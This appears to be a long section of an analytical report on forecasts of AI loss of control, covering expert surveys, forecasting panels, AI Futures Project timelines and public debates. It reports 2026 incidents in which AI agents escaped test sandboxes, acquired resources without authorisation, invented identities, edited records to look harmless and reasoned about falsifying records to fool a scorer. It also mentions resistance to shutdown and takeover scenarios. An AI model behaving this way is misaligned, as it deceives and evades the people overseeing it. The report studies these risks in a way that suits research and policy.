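IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2, which looks low by IST's own criteria. Its analysis found three indicators in the AISI case alone (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), which is one of the marks of Level 4. The analysis also came out on August 6, before METR described the falsified records or anyone outside OpenAI had reported the wiki activity. However, the incidents were not widespread and came from tests with some safeguards switched off. The scale combines how common, how harmful and how reversible a problem is, so a rare but serious incident can fit several levels.

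The scale is more useful for identifying what has not yet happened. Similar behaviour in ordinary products with their safeguards on would be a more serious sign, but AISI had seen no clear indication of it. Another would be agents falsifying records to hide their actions from the people running them. AISI's agent did deceive outsiders, by inventing identities and by editing its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it in public. But in the cases METR saw, when agents reasoned about falsifying records, their aim was always to fool the automated scorer. An agent that paid for its own computing power would also have solved the problem of getting money, which still stops others. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number during one of Anthropic's tests and failed.

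The clearest sign would be activity that continued from somewhere else after an operator had ended every run it knew about. That would be the third event, survival, and if nobody could stop the activity, it would approach Level 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that systems may already be in wide use by the time an incident reaches Level 4. People may also overlook the signs, as the wiki's moderator did when treating the agents' posts as ordinary spam.

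## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and their track record

In most surveys, people estimate when AI will match human workers or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and neither estimate translates easily into a date for an escape. Few forecasting questions come closer to loss of control than one that researchers put to 22 people in the spring of 2023. The question was roughly how likely an evaluator was to find, by the end of 2030, an AI system that could copy itself, pay for its own computers and keep running while people tried to stop it. None of the agents that escaped in 2026 showed that it could do all three.

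### A forecast about replication and shutdown

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran it with two groups of 11 people. The "concerned" group were experts who thought AI fairly likely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Nine of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually in geopolitics or economics. At the start, the median estimate of the risk was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics.

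Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk. One was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for autonomous replication, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation when operating "in the wild". The evidence had to come from real-world conditions or a close simulation of them. The table gives each group's median answers.

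| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds all three abilities by the end of 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if so | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if not | 23% | 0.1% |

The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but a demonstration of such abilities would raise their estimate tenfold. The concerned group already thought the abilities plausible, so they would learn less from a demonstration. Some of them said it would worry them more because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought. Others said it would reassure them because evaluators would have caught the problem in time for people to respond. If nobody found the abilities by 2030, the concerned group would become slightly less worried, because years of progress would have passed without the abilities appearing.

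Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to this question to narrow the gap between the two sides more than any other, but only by about 5%. In their example, a sceptic starts at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. A negative answer would narrow the gap to about 19 percentage points, while a positive one would widen it to about 30, because the concerned participant would move much further than the sceptic.

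The Institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so the 25% and 1% figures are not a poll of expert opinion. They are also less stable than they look, since the concerned group's median was 40% when it spent only ten minutes on a slightly different version of the question.

One sceptic pointed out that a positive finding would not require a system to have escaped, and that models might have the three abilities only barely. The evaluator also decides what counts as evading deactivation. METR's assessment in early 2026 did not meet the criteria because it found that agents could not yet make a rogue deployment highly robust, but the question stays open for another four years.

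Another question was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy a system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The median forecast was 30% in the concerned group and 5% among the sceptics. The list of qualifying behaviours included autonomous hacking, so the Hugging Face attack probably counts as power-seeking. But OpenAI ended the agents' runs, which may not count as disabling the model, so a judge could reasonably resolve the question as yes or no.

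Rosenberg and colleagues use the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" to show that two forecasters can both answer 90% and mean different things. One who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system defying powerful governments, while one who doesn't may picture a case that only technically counts as resistance. The laboratory results of 2025 were closer to the technical case.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

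The Institute also runs a much larger project, a panel of more than 300 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project and reported results from its first three surveys. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison. The surveys have run roughly monthly since mid-2025. Panelists usually give a probability for a precisely defined event, or the years by which they consider it 25%, 50% and 75% likely, and explain their reasoning in writing.

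Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median from this panel is therefore not a consensus, and even if the Institute could identify its best forecaster, that person would still give a wide range of dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They gave estimates for two scenarios of AI progress to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The table gives the median expert's estimates.

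| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about 12 over the shortest. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a catastrophe on this scale could happen. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

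Panelists considered a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 31% chance by 2035, but this is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Panelists mostly expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and either could happen without any AI system escaping control.

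The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a separate survey, conducted in April and May and published in June, on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. Panelists considered a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

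Headlines can easily omit that these dates assume AGI will arrive. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median date of 2050 if it arrives, is giving only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. That expert's overall chance reaches 50% at the date when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The median expert's conditional forecast reached 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between those two percentages, the unconditional median is around 2057.

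The question repeated in June was about AI's overall impact by 2040, not the date of AGI. It used a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Over nine months in which the best models' time horizons multiplied, average ratings rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of those who answered both times changed their rating by no more than a point.

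For AGI itself, the nearest comparison is a tournament the Institute held in 2022. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Since then, the superforecasters' median has apparently moved 13 years earlier and the experts' four years later. But the definitions and participants differed, so this is weak evidence that either group changed its mind.

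### Fifty years of surveys, and what wording does to them

Researchers have asked such questions since the early 1970s, when Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about the future of machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that one question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

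Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a system that matches or beats an ordinary person in most professions. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The average year for a 50% chance was much later, 2081, because a few people chose very distant dates. Only 4% said the chance would never reach 50%. At a conference in 2006, 41% of those who answered had said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, but they were a different audience answering a more demanding question.

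The best evidence that question wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be similar. But the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years.

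The framing of a question also affects forecasts, though less than the definition does. Half of the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), says that this sort of framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years. That is about as large as the real change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier.

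AI Impacts also asked about extinction in three ways. The median probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning loss of control apparently made the danger easier to imagine. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the first question left the median at 5%, although a deadline should lower it unless respondents had already assumed one.

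### From these answers to a date for escape

The control question in that survey is the closest any large survey comes to the subject, but it has no date. The other questions have dates for different events, so a forecaster has to make several assumptions to turn a date for human-level AI into a date for an escape.

Anyone who uses a forecast of human-level AI to predict when an AI system will escape has to assume that escape requires human-level AI. A brief escape does not, because agents got out of their test environments in 2026 without being able to do every job. Surviving a determined effort to remove it would take more skill, but nobody knows whether a system would need expertise beyond programming, in fields such as law. The forecaster also has to assume that a capable system would have the propensity and the opportunity to escape, and that defences will not improve too much in the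 meantime. In several of the surveys, respondents estimate when a capability will be feasible, which may be years before anyone builds or deploys the system.

The panel's medians imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but the panel did not estimate the chance of an escaped system surviving a serious attempt to stop it by then. If, to use invented figures, that chance were 20% with AGI and 5% without it, the overall chance would be 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 11%. Raising the 20% to 50% would make the overall chance 23%. If survival were equally likely with or without AGI, the AGI forecast would not affect the result.

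It is also hard to estimate the chance of irreversible loss of control from a forecast of AI-caused catastrophe. A terrorist could cause a catastrophe with a model that never left its operator's control, and a system could escape permanently without killing anyone. The chance of irreversible loss of control could therefore be higher or lower than the 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress.

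The adversarial collaboration shows how much these assumptions matter. Both groups gave a chance of around 90% that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But they differed by about four centuries on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and hold as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

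### How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody has a track record of predicting losses of control. Forecasters have mainly been scored on predictions of AI capabilities over a year or two, and they did reasonably well in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with results on several tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which consists of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills and the one most relevant to an escape, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

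Forecasters did much worse in 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published that October, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and both expected too little. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

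The panel's own forecasts have fared similarly. When the survey on timelines opened on April 20, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% reliability, by METR's measure, took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, which meant that more than four-fifths of the growth experts expected by December had already happened.

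A bigger surprise came in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues reported a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave only a 10% chance that AI would be responsible for solving one of a slightly wider set of famous problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave 20%. The Riemann hypothesis, which is in both sets, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026. One event can't discredit a forecast of 10% or 20%, since events with those odds should sometimes happen. So many misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of a problem.

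An older analysis of AI predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Forecasts of AI revenue in 2026, however, were too low. An escape depends partly on benchmark-like skills and partly on how institutions behave, so forecasters cannot correct for past errors simply by making every predicted date earlier.

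The record also does little to settle whether to believe superforecasters or domain experts about long-range risk. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants in the Institute's 2022 tournament on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, even though the experts considered AI much more dangerous. Todd's results are a reason to favour AI experts over superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but they aren't evidence about whether a more capable system would try to escape or whether anyone could stop it.

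Debate has not settled the matter either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament did little to change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. In the adversarial collaboration that followed, each group could summarise the other's case well. Yet the concerned group's median risk estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

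### Disputes over the questions and the samples

The panel's most criticised question asked about "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) objects that even this would be a great deal of progress. Because the question offered no slower scenario, panelists may have treated this one as the minimum and raised their expectations.

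One of the panel's researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the scenario that best matched their view, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The researcher added that other questions dealt with the extremes and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The point about matching is fair, but the scenarios may still have anchored panelists' answers, which the Institute could detect only by giving some panelists a different set. The critic's claim that the slow scenario is extremely aggressive is now weaker for software, where the best models complete about half of METR's 27-hour tasks, but not for household robots.

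A second criticism, that the Institute had misreported a forecast, was correct. The question was what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report. A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The mistake does not affect the later catastrophe estimates, because panelists gave those as probabilities under each scenario. But the fivefold difference compares rapid progress with a slow scenario that still includes considerable progress, so it does not apply to a world in which AI stagnates.

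The same critic cites a stranger result from 2023. When the Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. The panel's researcher attributed this to the difficulty of expressing very small probabilities and did not think it showed that wording distorts surveys in general. Even if that is right, the difficulty is greatest for numbers like the probability of a catastrophe.

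Short summaries can also distort survey findings. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that the Institute's blog post about an early 2026 survey presented superforecasters as "bullish" on AI's forecasting skill, while the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm, so it has a commercial interest in how people compare its forecasters with AI.

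Who responds can also bias a survey. Müller and Bostrom drew two of their four groups from conferences they had organised or hosted. At the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 65% of participants responded, compared with 10% of members of a Greek professional association for AI. The AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave, on average, a 24% chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, three times the figure from the most-cited AI researchers. The four groups' median dates for human-level AI differed less, ranging from 2040 to 2050.

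Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey responded, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. Highly cited researchers were less likely to respond, but 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents, so seniority seems to make little difference. Profession also seems to make little difference. In the panel's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. Neither result shows how people who declined to take part would have answered.

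### Whether such probabilities belong in policy

Some critics think better questions and samples would not solve the problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable past cases to count, as insurers do with house fires, and no well-tested laws to calculate from, as astronomers do with asteroids.

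Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods, and that most evidence of forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years. One of their own results was unstable. The concerned group estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, assuming AI had first caused two escalating disasters by 2030. The median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, so the disasters at first seemed to raise the risk and later seemed to lower it.

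One reply is that policy may not need a precise number. A participant in the sceptical group argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying and a 25% chance should lead to the same response, since both are "too damn high". This argument works for precautions that would be worthwhile at either figure. It is less convincing for measures such as halting AI development for years, which could reasonably be justified at 25% but not at 1%. It also doesn't apply to someone who thinks the true figure is 1 in 15 million.

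Sarma and colleagues agree that too few of the field's forecasts have been settled to show whose probabilities deserve trust. They recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios worth planning for, much as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on its probability. This partly answers the objection, but mostly by giving up the probabilities. They also observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance, and they want forecasters to estimate the risk with and without specific measures. The panel's slow and rapid scenarios are a step towards this, although no government can simply choose between them. Officials would find it more useful to know how much identity checks at cloud companies reduce the chance of a lasting escape.

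## Individual forecasts and the public dispute over them

Unlike a survey median, the reasoning some individual forecasters publish is detailed enough to show which assumption produces which date. In late 2026, their dates for AI that could replace the best human researchers ranged from 2027 to the 2040s. The dispute became political that September, when the heads of several AI companies and the US president joined it after a resignation from Anthropic.

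### How the AI Futures Project builds a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a US research group, became known for a scenario it published in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might take over AI research and then surpass people at nearly everything else. It has one ending in which companies race ahead and lose control of their systems, and another in which they slow down and keep control. The title misled some readers because 2027 was only the single most likely year, and more than half of the probability fell in later years.

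The group's forecasts follow a sequence of milestones.

- An Automated Coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

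Loss of control is a possible next step, if the resulting systems pursue aims that people did not intend and nobody can stop them.

The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Its model estimated how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) developers would need to build a system with a long enough horizon to qualify. The required length is a judgment, and METR has no tasks that long to check it against. The later milestones depend heavily on "research taste", a system's skill at choosing which experiments to run. As that skill improves, AI speeds up the research that produces the next system.

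The forecast dates have moved several times. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and nobody else in the group expected it sooner. By November 10, Lifland and colleagues all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

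The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

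| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

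The agreement between the rows is less reassuring than it looks, because much of the evidence describes a single company. The last row also depends on the combinations of settings that the model's builders had considered least likely, because it keeps only the simulated futures that match the new evidence. If 300 of 10,000 simulated futures match, for example, the new median is the date by which half of those 300 reach the milestone. Discarding the other 9,700 is sound if the model is broadly right. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the evidence was so unlikely under their model but came to no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulated futures to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

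None of these methods calculates the chance of losing control, so estimating it is the step that depends most on judgement. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (make it reliably do what people intend), and that a misaligned one would build its successors. The incidents of 2026 make this a reasonable worry, but there is no trend line from which to forecast it. Someone could accept every date in the table and still expect people to stay in control.

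### Whether AI research will speed itself up

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo said people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which better AI finds ways to use a fixed stock of chips more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and so on for many rounds before the loop stops. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%, arguing that the evidence doesn't support a higher number. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

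A small difference in how the loop behaves can change the forecast dates by years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes 12 months. Five such gains would take about 33 months if each took 70% as long as the one before, but about nine years if each took 130% as long because the easy discoveries came first. A year or two of data on research speed can't reliably distinguish the two cases, so well-informed people can read the same METR report and make forecasts more than a decade apart.

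Kokotajlo and Erdil are closer on policy than on dates. If both thought that loss of control was 50% likely after such an explosion (another invented figure), Kokotajlo would put the overall risk of losing control this way above 25%, and Erdil would put it at 5% to 10%. They agreed that either number is high enough to require a plan. Erdil also made predictions that can be checked sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

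Paul Christiano, a former head of the US government's AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was speaking as a private citizen. If nobody slows down, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and the takeover risk significantly above 10%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that its arrival would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time.

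The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little less than even. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it unlikely but realistic that people will lose control of the future that year, and distinguishes the point of no return from a visible takeover. People waiting for a clear sign might therefore not recognise the loss of control until well after it had become irreversible. Mowshowitz also complains that many people shortened their forecasts in November because of evidence that AI companies had been publishing for months.

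Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, objected that they had seen nothing like this there. Patel (2026) partly agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, having argued for a year and a half that models' weak ability to learn makes them less productive. The objection is good evidence about ordinary offices but weaker evidence about AI research, where companies have the most reason to automate and the staff know the tools best.

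### Whether AI could manage without people

AI runs on machines that people build, power and repair. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when that might change. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI so well integrated with mines, factories, power plants and robots that it could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

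Lee's main reason is experience with robots. Six years before the debate, Lee saw a company's sidewalk delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots lack the touch and fine control of a human hand, wear out too quickly, and cost too much to repair. Once somebody builds a good prototype, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

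Cotra replies that the brains of today's robots hold them back more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful, and the remaining question is how many robots are needed. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. Their total output will reach about 5 million after eight more years and 100 million after a little over 12. Needing 100 million robots instead of 5 million would therefore delay the date by only a little over four years, as long as the doubling continues.

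Durability could matter more. A factory making 5 million robots a year would have fewer than 100,000 working at any moment if each lasted a week, but up to 50 million if each lasted 10 years. This supports Lee's emphasis on repair, although the argument would be weaker if robots could repair one another.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but manuals leave out. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be so profitable. She also expects future systems to be better at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee isn't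 sure that labour is what limits chip production, and points to the many scattered jobs elsewhere that resist automation. For example, if the AI economy needs a metal from a mine in Chile and robots can do 99% of the mining, a person still has to be there to do the other 1%.

Cotra's argument is stronger for the profitable parts of the supply chain than for the obscure ones. For the obscure parts, it relies on general-purpose robots, or on a superintelligence inventing semi-biological technology that needs no conventional factories. Lee doesn't rule out such an invention but thinks it could take decades.

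Both named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if the share of chip and power production done by machines did not rise over the next few years. Cotra also wants someone to estimate how many people the current AI population depends on (Cotra guesses tens of millions) and to track that number as it shrinks. Lee would expect an earlier date if production of cheap, reliable humanoid robots took off, even if their hands were poor. Rapid progress in specialised robots would not persuade Lee, who expects such machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and leave an essential part to people.

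Self-sufficiency is a much stricter condition than escape. An escaped system can run on rented or stolen computers, using chips and electricity that people produce without knowingly helping it, and could survive for as long as nobody finds it. A self-sufficient system would need to replace the whole supply chain. Lee's 50-year median for self-sufficiency is therefore compatible with an escape next year.

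It matters more for whether a loss of control is irreversible. As long as AI depends on tens of millions of workers, people could in principle stop it by agreeing to refuse to work, though they might have to bring down much of the economy too. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced or willing people might be enough to keep the system going. Lee thinks the number would have to stay in the tens of millions, but accepts that an AI could direct a society of willing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Control could therefore be lost irreversibly well before AI is self-sufficient.

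### Control as ordinary engineering

Another group rejects the idea that people will lose control of AI once it reaches some threshold of capability. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who distrust estimates of existential risk, compare AI with electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology and adapt to it. They think people can keep control through familiar measures, including audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, together with institutions that require them. They also argue that businesses will not give a system important work until it has proved reliable at less important work, so one that followed instructions too literally to be safe would fail long before it had much power.

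The record of 2026 gives this view mixed support. Ordinary monitoring ended the AI Security Institute's incident within an hour of the alert, and a simple signature check made models much more willing to stop. But OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, and its agents got out again a day later. Those agents were also still in testing, so they had not begun to earn trust gradually in the way Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their remedies look right for the incidents so far, but the assumption that institutions will apply them in time is weak. The engineering for better sandboxes existed in July, and OpenAI did not have it in place.

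Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a view of control similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can inspect it and whether they will hold it back. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about the speed of AI development and whether careful work can keep up.

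Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has been more dismissive. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI soon becoming a threat to humanity was "complete B.S.", and has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that planning requires. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares many of those doubts, but told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AI needs much stronger oversight. Both statements predate the escapes and mathematical results of 2026. LeCun's technical argument is now weaker for software and mathematics, though Lee's doubts about robots suggest that it may still hold for physical work.

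Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's warning about growing dependence on AI applies whichever of these positions is right, because dependence can grow without an intelligence explosion or a robot workforce. It is the more concrete risk in that people can already observe it, but that doesn't make the risk of AI escaping control any smaller.

### The September 2026 dispute

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon called their safety work inadequate under such commercial pressure, though not fake, and said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a less careful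 competitor to overtake them if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem.

Hubinger's and Lee's estimates describe different events, but they conflict if, as Cotra argues, AI could not carry out human extinction without first becoming self-sufficient. Hubinger's estimate would then imply more than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 10 years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. Hubinger might answer that a system could kill everyone without being able to survive afterwards, but such a system would need goals that could be achieved without its survival.

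That weekend, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks, including loss of control, can catch up. His plan included a coordinated slowdown by companies and countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably.

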